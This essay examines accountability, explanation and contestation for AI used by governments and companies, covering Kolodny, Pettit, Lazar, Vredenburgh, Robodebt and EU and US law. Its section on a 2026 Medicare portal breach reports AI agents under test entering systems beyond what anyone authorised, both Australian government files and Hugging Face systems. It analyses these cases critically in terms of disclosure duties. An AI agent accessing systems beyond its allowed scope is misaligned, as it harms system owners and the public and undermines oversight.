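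Directive control raises the most difficulty. Kolodny treats an election victory as an instruction to carry out the winner's platform. According to Valliere's summary, this works only if voters have a wide enough range of candidates, reliable information about what each would do, and the freedom to form their own judgment. They must vote based on what they expect candidates to do, and candidates must adapt their plans to win votes. Citizens must also be able to take part in parties and movements.

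AI makes several of these conditions harder to meet. Voters cannot instruct a government about a surveillance or targeting system whose existence it keeps secret. A government may also adopt a system built after the election, in which case its platform contains no instruction about that system.

Kolodny's 2025 replies help with the second difficulty. He says that representatives need not be bound to the last election. They can act on what they expect voters to decide at the next one, if that is predictable. They may also try to persuade the public by rational argument, but he rules out continuing a policy after such argument has demonstrably failed to make it something that could count as the People's will. A minister could therefore introduce an unforeseen AI system democratically, but she would have to explain it well enough for the public to form a view, so secrecy defeats this version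 too.

Kolodny's account leaves a gap between elections. Wilson recalls Rousseau's jibe that the English were free only when they voted, and asks whether citizens under Kolodny's account would be equal only then. Kolodny replies that between elections no procedure settles what an equal response to everyone's demands would be. Wilson suspects that some responses could still count as less equal than others, which seems right. For example, an official who took calls about an AI system only from its manufacturer would clearly be responding unequally.

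### Are people under a supervised superior subordinate twice?

Valliere accepts that citizens need control over officials but denies that this control removes their inferiority. A citizen facing an official is dealing with someone more powerful than she is, and her share in a vote at another time and place does not change that. Valliere compares the official to a proximate cause, which is still a cause even when another lies behind it. He asks why adding a second questionable hierarchy should resolve the first. In his view, equal influence makes citizens equal to one another but not to the official.

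The charge of double subordination succeeds against the emperor, since the slave has two superiors. It is much weaker against a democracy, because the People is not a natural person and so cannot be a second master. Valliere accepts this. He can still say that particular people behind the collective have more influence than others, but then the arrangement fails Kolodny's requirement of equal influence.

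The official's own superiority is a harder problem. Valliere says that, on Kolodny's definition, a person is inferior wherever someone else has and exercises greater power, so tempering cannot remove the inferiority. Kolodny can answer that only untempered inequalities are objectionable. He admits, in a passage Valliere quotes, that officials in a representative democracy are less fully tempered than those in a direct one. For him, the question is whether popular control is enough when combined with impersonal reasons and limited discretion. In his 2025 replies, he adds that representatives must strive to do the People's will. If an official does so, a citizen who obeys her is not giving way to her personal wishes.

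This reply seems good for an official with narrow instructions, but it becomes less convincing the more she decides for herself. Valliere also doubts that officials ever have only an equal influence over the public. An official who controls AI systems that citizens rely on for political information would have an obvious way to get more than her share of influence, and she would then help shape her own instructions.

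### When the powerful can question everyone else

Equals can be accountable to each other. Where power is unequal, Kolodny also asks for upward unaccountability, meaning that the less powerful should not have to answer to the more powerful. The secret ballot prevents a minister from making citizens justify their votes and penalising bad justifications. If he could do this, he would gain the same power over them that elections give them over him.

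The most sensible reading of upward unaccountability is that people should not have to justify their lives in general to those with power over them, and especially not the way they judge and criticise the powerful. People would still have to explain themselves to officials in some cases, as when taxpayers file returns or defendants answer charges. A general law normally defines and limits these duties, and the officials who enforce them have to answer for how they do it.

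Monitoring everyone closely used to be too expensive. No employer could afford a supervisor for every worker, and no government could read everyone's letters. AI can read each conversation, rate each task and score each citizen at little expense. The people being monitored usually cannot inspect the system, let alone the executives or officials who use it. Valliere, who is not writing about AI, argues that states already seek as much information as possible about citizens while hiding their own workings. He adds that officeholders can use better access to information to entrench their power.

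In one respect, monitoring people is worse than making them account for themselves. Nobody has to ask them anything, so they lose the chance to reply that normally comes with being held to account. A worker whose manager summons her to explain a slow afternoon can say that a machine broke down, but one whose monitoring score drops may never learn that anyone drew a conclusion from it. The controller still gets the information and the power to impose consequences.

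Suppose a developer that reads its users' conversations publishes a thorough explanation of its monitoring and takes questions about it. Downward accountability of this kind does little to offset the imbalance between the developer and its users, because the two sides learn such different things. The developer's staff may learn about a user's health, debts and opinions, and can close her account, while she learns only about a policy. The developer does show her some respect by explaining itself, and shows more if it also lets her see and correct what it has recorded about her.

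The damage to popular control is more serious. Kolodny requires citizens' influence to be informed and autonomous. Citizens who suspect that officials score their political messages have reason to keep quiet, and officials who know each citizen's fears can manipulate citizens more easily. Elections and public questioning cannot easily repair this damage, because both depend on the judgment and courage that monitoring has weakened.

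Whether accountability can compensate for monitoring depends largely on what the monitoring is for. A developer might scan requests only for attempts to build weapons, use the results for nothing else, and give anyone it suspends a hearing before someone independent. Strict limits on discretion and a duty to answer for mistakes could then plausibly compensate for the intrusion. They could not if the developer or a government also tracked who was criticising it.

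### The republican alternative

For republican theorists, accountability matters because it checks the power to interfere. In Pettit's 2026 draft, one party interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination is the unchecked power to interfere, and it becomes clearly objectionable when it threatens people's basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in their society. People are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power of interference.

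Pettit describes three powers through which a state could dominate its citizens. Corralling power lets it keep them within its borders. A constitutional right to leave deals with this power, at least on the home state's side. Discriminatory power lets it treat like cases differently as it pleases. The rule of law restrains this power, probably with the help of independent courts and branches of government that check one another. Discretionary power lets it impose whatever general laws it wants, regardless of citizens' views. Restraining this power takes elections and opportunities to contest decisions.

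Kolodny's secondary factors, including accountability, appear in this scheme mainly as safeguards against discrimination. This limits what accountability to individuals can achieve. A government might decide, without consulting anyone, that an AI system will score all welfare claimants. The welfare agency could then answer every complaint of unequal treatment and correct every error without giving claimants a say in that decision.

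Pettit considers popular control adequate if it passes what he calls the tough-luck test. People who dislike a decision must have good reason to think that it went against them through tough luck, and not because of the authorities' ill will or indifference. His example is a decision to build a prison in someone's backyard. The authorities may even have been hostile, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without their hostility. A claimant whom an AI system refuses might also just have had tough luck. But if nobody can tell her how the system reached its result, it is hard to see what good reason she could have for thinking so.

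#### Does good conduct suffice?

Pettit's main criticism of Kolodny is that the tempering factors might be only ideals that officials choose to live up to. He uses the example of Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. He argues that if the problem is subordination, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely goodwilled and perhaps to regret the power the law gives him, whereas if the problem is domination, the law has to change.

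Pettit admits that it is not entirely clear which way Kolodny understands the factors. But the voluntary reading does not suit downward accountability, whatever the right reading of the other factors. Someone who explains herself only when she chooses to is not accountable on Schedler's, Bovens's or Lindberg's definition. So an AI executive who answers users' questions out of kindness has not satisfied this factor.

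The draft also claims that subordination, unlike domination, requires the weaker party to be aware of the other's power, which seems too strong. If it were true, a person whom an AI system secretly scores might be dominated without being anyone's inferior, an awkward result for Kolodny. But Pettit himself reports that, for Kolodny, the stronger party's exercise of power is enough for subordination. Pettit then adds that this is "presumably" in a way that the weaker party registers. Without that addition, secret scoring can subordinate people too.

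#### Who checks the People?

Building on work by Thomas Simpson, Kolodny objects that whoever checks a dominator, including the People, could also dominate. Pettit replies that some groups, such as a local council, can form new plans as circumstances change, while others, such as a team of lifeguards, have ready plans for a limited set of emergencies. He thinks the People are like the lifeguards, with procedures for electing representatives and challenging the government but none for picking on a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

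The reply works for a public with few and limited powers, but it is harder to reconcile with Kolodny's demand for directive control. The more freely and often the People can instruct officials, the more they resemble the council. If voters can elect a party that promises to turn an AI surveillance system on an unpopular minority, they have a way to pick on that minority. Giving the public close control over AI therefore requires legal limits on what the public can order.

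### From governments to companies

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), argues that many American workers live under a government at work. Their employers issue orders, enforce them with penalties, and sometimes regulate what workers do in their own time. She calls a government private when the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Both complaints also appear in the arguments about control and recognition.

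Her description fits a warehouse whose managers use AI to set the pace of work and discipline workers who fall behind. It fits a developer's relation to its users less well, because the developer gives users no orders and they usually lose less by leaving than a worker does. Users can still complain that they have no say and no standing when the company changes a service they depend on.

Kolodny sees less need for tempering in a firm than in a state. On Valliere's account, he thinks law can limit what bosses may command and in what contexts, though he admits that those limits mean little where an employer can dismiss people at any time for any reason, and that leaving is costly for workers whose skills are tied to one firm. He relies more on the legal order above the firm, which workers have an equal opportunity to influence. In his view, the People control the state and the state controls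 the company, so nobody is subordinate to the chief executive as an individual.

Valliere finds this argument weak, and each step is open to doubt when applied to AI companies. A state may in principle be able to overrule a developer's decision, but executives decide most questions about their models without public instruction. Users abroad can't vote in the state that regulates the company. And if the company can shape what voters read and believe, its executives have more than an equal say over the state. Still, the argument is more specific than most demands for "accountability" about what would have to change.

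Pettit can take a more direct approach because he thinks a corporation can itself dominate consumers. He would look to employment and corporate law, and to rights such as the right to organise a strike. He adds that people may need material support when a new technology makes their skills worthless, partly so that others cannot exploit their need by pushing them into contracts under which they are likely to be dominated. A translator who has lost her trade to AI may accept constant monitoring in her next job because she cannot afford to refuse it, and she still could not afford to refuse if she had a right to question the company's executives.

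## The duty to explain

Voting against an official or complaining about an executive is of little use to people who cannot find out what that person did. In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a policy named "Catch and Revoke", under which officials use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Zeynep Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites reports that 1,400 visas were revoked within six weeks. The State Department showed the students no evidence and did not explain how it was using the tool. The students could not correct mistakes about themselves, and American voters could not judge the policy. Philosophers have derived different duties of explanation from these two complaints.

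### Lazar's argument from publicity

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, is mainly concerned with the public's complaint. His argument goes as follows:

1. People who use AI systems to make decisions about others have power over them. They can shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs, and those people cannot do the same in return.
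2. Unless something overwhelmingly important is at stake, nobody may exercise such power without procedural legitimacy and proper authority, however good the results.
3. Power has legitimacy and authority only if reasonably competent members of the political community can tell that it does.
4. They can tell only if the powerful are able to explain their decisions, including the systems they use to make them.
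5. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions to the community.

Procedural legitimacy concerns how people use power. They must stay within set limits, follow rules that others know in advance, treat like cases alike, and face challenge and possible replacement. Proper authority concerns who may use power. For Lazar, it comes from authorisation by the people subject to that power, usually through democratic processes. Catch and Revoke could fail either standard even if every student who lost a visa deserved to lose it.

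The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement. One reason for it is practical, since people cannot hold an official to a standard if they cannot tell whether he met it. Another is that authorising someone resembles consenting to something, and consent given in ignorance is doubtful. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. He may be a constable, but he cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to give him authority and failed.

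Lazar also claims that if you cannot tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they are not. This seems too strong, because an employer who secretly follows a fair procedure has treated the applicants equally, though they can reasonably resent not knowing it. But the argument does not need this claim. If legitimacy includes being open to challenge, a secret procedure lacks part of it, because people cannot challenge a procedure they cannot see.

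On this view, the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, and also to the individuals whose freedom their decisions limit. It is enough that they can explain the system on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could use to assess it. They need not write to everyone about every decision. Where secrecy has a good purpose, the public's representatives can hear the explanation in private. Lazar gives the example of an army that uses AI against its adversaries. The army owes the adversaries no explanation, but it must explain itself to the representatives of the civilians it protects, because it acts in the civilians' name and with their resources.

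This duty can exclude people who have Kolodny's claim against inferiority, which belongs to anyone under the power. In the army example, the people whom a military system marks as targets would receive no explanation, although few people are more completely under someone else's power.

#### Do companies owe the same explanations?

Governments act in the public's name. Lazar says that most companies act only with the public's permission, given through laws that allow them to trade. They must be able to show this permission, but the full procedural standards may not apply to them. Some companies, however, govern on the public's behalf. For instance, states make online platforms enforce copyright law, and platforms write their own rules where legislators have written none. Lazar thinks these companies must meet much the same standards as public bodies.

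A developer that decides how a chatbot will answer hundreds of millions of people's questions about drugs, elections or suicide is arguably governing in this sense. On Lazar's account, users' consent to the terms of service counts only if they had a reasonable alternative, and staying out of digital life altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one. Users also cannot consent for other people, whose details a company may infer from what the users share.

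### Can power be legitimate if nobody can tell?

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues against the principle that legitimacy is transparent, meaning that anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether a government is legitimate. This principle is close to Lazar's publicity requirement.

Brinkmann's main example is a talented student of colour at a racist and classist college. Tutors mark him more harshly than his classmates, other students denigrate him, and he drops out. The dean is not openly prejudiced, but he sees only tough teaching and banter, and the student may come to believe that he lacked talent. Many people in societies with slavery or colonial exploitation were in no position to recognise even these worse injustices. Since extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, Brinkmann concludes that illegitimacy can escape notice.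 He adds that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the political order they live in. If a regime were illegitimate only when its subjects could see that it was, a regime that shaped their beliefs thoroughly enough would be beyond criticism.

Lazar wrote before this article appeared, but his argument suggests a reply. Under the publicity requirement, power is legitimate only if competent people can tell that it is. This is consistent with Brinkmann's examples, in which people mistake illegitimate power for legitimate power. Lazar can still criticise a regime that keeps its subjects from recognising injustice, because it fails the publicity requirement.

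Brinkmann poses a harder case for Lazar, in which Anthony is conscripted into a war that is just for reasons only senior politicians and diplomats know. Brinkmann agrees that forcing Anthony to fight is troubling, but if the war is legitimate anyway, the publicity requirement is false. Lazar could reply that Anthony's representatives may hear the reasons in private. But Anthony still could not tell whether the war is just, so the premise would become a claim about what his representatives can know. The requirement, if read strictly, might also leave almost no government legitimate, because people who would not notice a deep injustice can hardly claim to know that there is none.

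Lazar's best answer is probably his remark that legitimacy comes in degrees, whereas Brinkmann treats it as something a government either has or lacks. Brinkmann objects to this kind of answer because anyone who wants as much transparency as possible will have to prefer crude theories of legitimacy to better, more complicated ones. This is a fair objection to choosing theories for their transparency, but it has much less force against requiring an official to open a file. The publicity requirement survives in a weaker form, in which people's ignorance counts against the legitimacy of the powerful only if the powerful could remove it by explaining themselves. This is enough to support a substantial duty for those who control AI, because they choose much of the secrecy themselves.

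### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that individuals have a right to explanation because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This means being able to tell decision-makers what they want from a rule, plan their lives to meet it, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The right applies to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that control goods such as jobs and credit.

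Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for. Every employer turned him down. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants in Behm's position would not have known they had grounds for one. A low score is evidence that something may have gone wrong, but to contest it, an applicant also needs to know what the score is supposed to measure and why the employer thinks it matters.

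Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state their rules, the main reasons for them, and what generally helps someone to meet them, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay a loan. She does not ask for a personal explanation in every case, which would cost too much, but suggests that experts could help people use the general one for free. Australia's automated search for welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, shows how useful a general explanation can be. The system calculated debts as if people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who learned that rule could see why her debt notice was wrong without knowing any computer science.

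Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary, but they protect different people. Vredenburgh's argument gives Ben, the foreign resident whose disability payments an AI system stopped, as strong a claim as Ana's, because both depend on the same agency. Lazar's gives Ana an additional claim as one of the people who authorise the agency. Vredenburgh's right, however, gives little to users who can easily switch chatbots. It also does not cover some of the most important questions. An agency could explain its rules to every claimant and never have to tell the public why it handed the decisions to a machine.

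### What controllers can explain, and who can check it

A controller might have to explain why a model produced a particular output, what rules and values were built into the model, or why someone decided to train, release or adopt it. People who complain that AI is a "black box" are usually talking about its outputs.

Single outputs are hard to explain. One common method is to give a counterfactual, such as telling a refused visa applicant that she would have succeeded with more money in the bank. Other methods build a simpler model that imitates the complex one and list the inputs that seem to have mattered most. Pamuk warns that the simpler model may not imitate the complex one closely enough. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the kind of explanation people want, and would rather judge them by their outcomes. Large language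 models add a further problem. If an employer asks a chatbot why it rejected a CV, it will produce fluent reasons that may have had nothing to do with the rejection. The applicant can check the facts about herself, but she would need access to the model to check whether the explanation fits it.

An explanation can also increase the power of the person who gives it. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that uses counterfactuals to tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. With so much at stake, the parents would have little choice but to comply. The agency would have told them how to meet the program's requirements without giving them an account that let them judge whether those requirements made sense.

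The rules and values in a model are easier to explain, because people chose many of them. Lazar mentions COMPAS, a program that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The head of the company that makes it could affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Citizens can understand and dispute a choice like that without following the program's calculations. Pamuk thinks governments should concentrate on explaining what a system is for, why they chose a particular measure of success, how well the system meets it, and who gains and loses. For Catch and Revoke, officials would have to defend what they count as support for terrorism, which matters more than a list of suspicious phrases.

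Some developers of general-purpose models now publish long documents about how they want the models to behave. Outsiders can partly check whether the models behave as described by testing them, but they can't learn from those tests why a developer chose one rule over another or whose objections it overruled.

People decide whether to train or release a model by reading test results and considering costs and competitors. A company can explain, as Lazar says institutions generally can, what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide, without exploring anybody's private motives. So the difficulty of understanding neural networks does not excuse executives from explaining their own decisions, where they have the most discretion. The company holds the records, and a court, regulator or investigator with access to them could check its explanation against them.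 The public usually sees only what the company publishes.

### What the law requires

| Legal duty | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Whoever makes the automated decision | The person affected | How they used the person's data to reach the result | In force |
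| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear whether it applies yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | How to interpret the system's output | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | The public, and a state office | Catastrophic risks, and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
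| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | The public, and a state office | Severe risks, and safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Taylor notes that lawyers have disputed whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to say how different personal data would have changed the result,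 which is the kind of explanation that worries Pamuk. If a company pleads trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which can then check the company's account and decide how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act would give people a more direct right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI to make decisions about, for example, their employment, credit or benefits. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, so it arguably began to apply in August 2026 as originally planned. But because it refers to a category of systems whose own rules are postponed, anyone who invoked it today could expect a dispute about whether it applies.

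The two American laws, by contrast, give no specific right to a person whom a model refused or misjudged. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments. This comes fairly close to explaining the decision to release the model, but it covers only catastrophic risks. Developers must also report the most serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reports to a New York office. Neither law lets a user demand to know why a company withdrew the model she relied on.

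### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how a company's explanation can go wrong even when it eventually gives one. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching public medical spending as part of an internal test. Early on 19 June Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The information it accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

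OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from nearly a hundred pages of official emails and text messages, shows that the company's security team had documented it by 12 August. From then on, at the latest, OpenAI had a duty to explain the breach to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It did not do so for four weeks. During that time, about a week before the government received notice, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a news report that HeadTopics reposted as *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The report does not say whether Altman knew of the breach then.

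The account arrived on 10 September as an email to an address where the public can report security problems. It described the weakness in the portal and what the agent had read, and offered a briefing and evidence. A technician could have used it, but it was late and sent to a poorly chosen address. Agency staff first saw it a day and a half later, during a routine check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September.

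By then the government had its own duty to explain. Australians first learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that he was "deeply disappointed" by OpenAI's delay. But a text message released later shows that the agency's head of information security had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the government's agreement. Officials had a good reason to stay silent while the portal was still exposed, but their silence is harder to justify for the nine days after they took it offline on 15 September.

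OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to defend that explanation before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian government therefore depended on OpenAI to learn what the company's agent had done.

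The hearing provided real answerability because the committee chose the questions and Kwon had to respond in public. But Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If an account is valuable partly because a powerful person acknowledges others' right to question him, a deputy can provide only some of that value.

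Vredenburgh's argument barely applies to this case, because nobody lost a benefit, a job or control of their medical records. Lazar's argument better explains why Australians had a complaint. Nobody in Australia had authorised the agent to enter non-public parts of a public body's system, and Australians could not object while the breach stayed secret.

After the hearing, on 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One of them, quoted in the Bot Mutiny blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government did not publish the review's findings. It released the emails and text messages on 23 November, after a senator had asked for them. The new rules are to form part of legislation planned for 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves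 whether to disclose such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech magazine Computertrends. The American laws would probably not have filled this gap, because most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and reports go to California rather than to the owner of the website.

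Public discussion has mostly been about the breach and the delay, and less about the more basic question of OpenAI's decision to run the test. Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. To explain the decision, OpenAI would have to say who allowed such an agent to run on live websites and what evidence led that person to think this was safe.

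### Outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had allowed more outside scrutiny of another incident. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an investigation using access that OpenAI had given it.

An account of this kind deserves more trust than a company's own, because METR had not run the test and could reach conclusions that OpenAI might dislike. But METR set out to explain the agents' behaviour, not how executives came to approve the test, and it could investigate only because OpenAI let it in.

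When METR's report came out, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and the Australian government would not hear of it for another two weeks. METR could check what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face because the public already knew that something had happened there, but nobody outside the company knew to ask about Medicare. To learn of the breach sooner, Australians would have needed a law requiring OpenAI to tell them, or an inspector who could read the company's records without its permission.

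## Channels for contesting decisions

A right to contest a decision goes further than a right to an explanation, because it lets the person subject to the decision challenge it before a forum that has the power to change it. Suppose Ana learns that an AI system stopped her disability payments because it had confused her with someone else. If she has only a right to an explanation, she has to hope that the official in charge will correct the mistake, whereas contesting the decision may force him to correct it.

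### Citizens as editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) compares citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors. Citizens act together as authors when they vote, because elections push politicians to look for policies the public has reason to want. When individuals or groups challenge a law or decision, they act as editors. Pettit thinks elections alone are not enough, because a majority can vote for its own interests at a minority's expense, and insiders can slip their interests into policy unnoticed. Editors are meant to catch these policies by asking whether a decision rests on considerations that everyone in public debate accepts as relevant, even if people weigh them differently.

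Pettit describes three ways editors exercise control. They can intervene by rejecting or changing an article. They can inhibit authors, who avoid writing what they expect the editors to reject. They also have what he calls virtual control over articles they leave alone, since they could have stepped in. When people contest official decisions, inhibition matters most where officials make thousands of them, because few people will appeal. But officials have no reason to anticipate challenges if losing one has no consequences for them.

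Just as editors can save themselves work by issuing guidelines, citizens can support rules that prevent bad decisions. In a later version, Pettit (2024) treats constitutional constraints of this kind as a separate form of control, alongside contesting decisions and selecting officeholders. In his 2026 draft, he counts challenges in the media and the streets, as well as in the courts, as contestation.

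One objection is that a right to contest decisions does not give people a share in making them. Bondsmen who elect their master would be much safer if they could appeal each of his orders to an impartial judge, but they would still have no part in choosing the orders. Channels for contesting decisions may also make influence less equal, since people with money, time and confidence are more likely to use them.

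Pettit can accept the first point, because he wants contestation in addition to elections. He also notes that editors often negotiate changes and so become something like co-authors. His answer is good for a democratic state but weak for an AI company, whose users have no elections and would have to rely on contestation alone. They would also lack Pettit's standard, which lets a citizen argue that a policy serves no public purpose. A company does not claim to act only for public purposes, so a user can usually appeal only to the law or the company's own rules.

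The second point is largely about design. Contestation favours the well-off much less if it is cheap and simple. An effective channel has to meet at least five conditions:

1. The person has notice of the decision, and of enough of the reasons to see what might be wrong with it.
2. She has standing, meaning that the rules allow her to bring a challenge.
3. The forum is independent of whoever made the decision.
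4. She can afford the procedure in money, time and effort.
5. The forum can order a remedy that the decision-maker must obey.

Failing one condition can be enough to make the others useless. Without notice, for example, even an excellent tribunal is no help.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a channel can meet most of these conditions and still fail. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, describes how the scheme worked. The system took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported earning in each one. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked her to prove that she had not under-reported her income, and demanded money back if she could not.

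Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported earning nothing while she was unemployed, but averaging would make it look as if she had hidden $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

Robodebt made welfare recipients prove that they did not owe a debt, although the person claiming a debt normally has to prove that it exists. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. Others could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department treated a failure to respond as confirmation of the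 debt.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the official summary of the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

#### Why winning appeals did not stop the scheme

Welfare recipients could appeal for free to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose rulings were binding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that the tribunal looked at the evidence afresh and replaced the official's decision with its own.

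Many of those who appealed won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. He found that recipients were not obliged to supply payslips to avoid a debt, the Goulburn Post reported. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* said the tribunal had rejected income averaging in 424 cases. That is about one case for every thousand people with an unlawful debt.

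Each ruling settled only the case in front of the tribunal. The department did not change its method or appeal, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in Carney's decisions. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. By not appealing, the department kept other recipients from learning that they could win on the same grounds.

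Some of the people responsible did not know about the defeats either. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key ruling and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her branch had about 400 staff. Her point about volume is fair, but it is a reason to have someone pick out the important rulings. The Royal Commission found that the department had no system for doing so.

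In Pettit's terms, recipients could intervene but had almost no power to inhibit the department. When the department lost an appeal, it lost only the debt in dispute, and most people never appealed.

The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation made matters worse. It concluded that the scheme complied with the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office. The scheme, which the department had paused in January 2017, resumed after the investigation with an undeserved official endorsement.

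#### What the courts and the Royal Commission did

The courts had more effect because a judgment could publicly settle whether averaging was legal, but the government could avoid a judgment. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid then brought a case for another recipient, Deanna Amato. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and conceded Amato's case.

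A class action followed, and in 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of $112 million, on top of the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund what it had taken. The court also declared that debts based only on averaging were invalid. The law firm had agreed to charge no fee unless it won and to cover the claimants if they lost. The judge doubted that anyone would have brought the case otherwise. Few people with a debt of a few thousand dollars could take on the financial risk of a lawsuit themselves.

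The Royal Commission could demand internal documents and question ministers and senior officials, which no individual claimant could do. Its report in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and made 57 recommendations. But recipients could not start a royal commission themselves. This one happened because the opposition promised it and won the 2022 election (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). This supports Pettit's view that contestation and elections need each other, since the election led to an inquiry that hundreds of successful appeals had not produced.

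The inquiry's findings then helped the claimants. They successfully appealed the first settlement, and in June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, the Federal Court approved a further $548.5 million, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). This includes $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each.

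Robodebt scores very differently depending on whether someone was challenging her own debt or the scheme behind it.

| Condition | Challenging one debt | Challenging the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partly met. People heard about the debt, but the early letters explained the calculation poorly. | Not met. The first-tier tribunal rulings stayed unpublished. |
| Standing | Met | Partly met. A recipient could bring a test case, but the department could cancel her debt. |
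| Independent forum | Met, through the tribunal | Met, through the courts |
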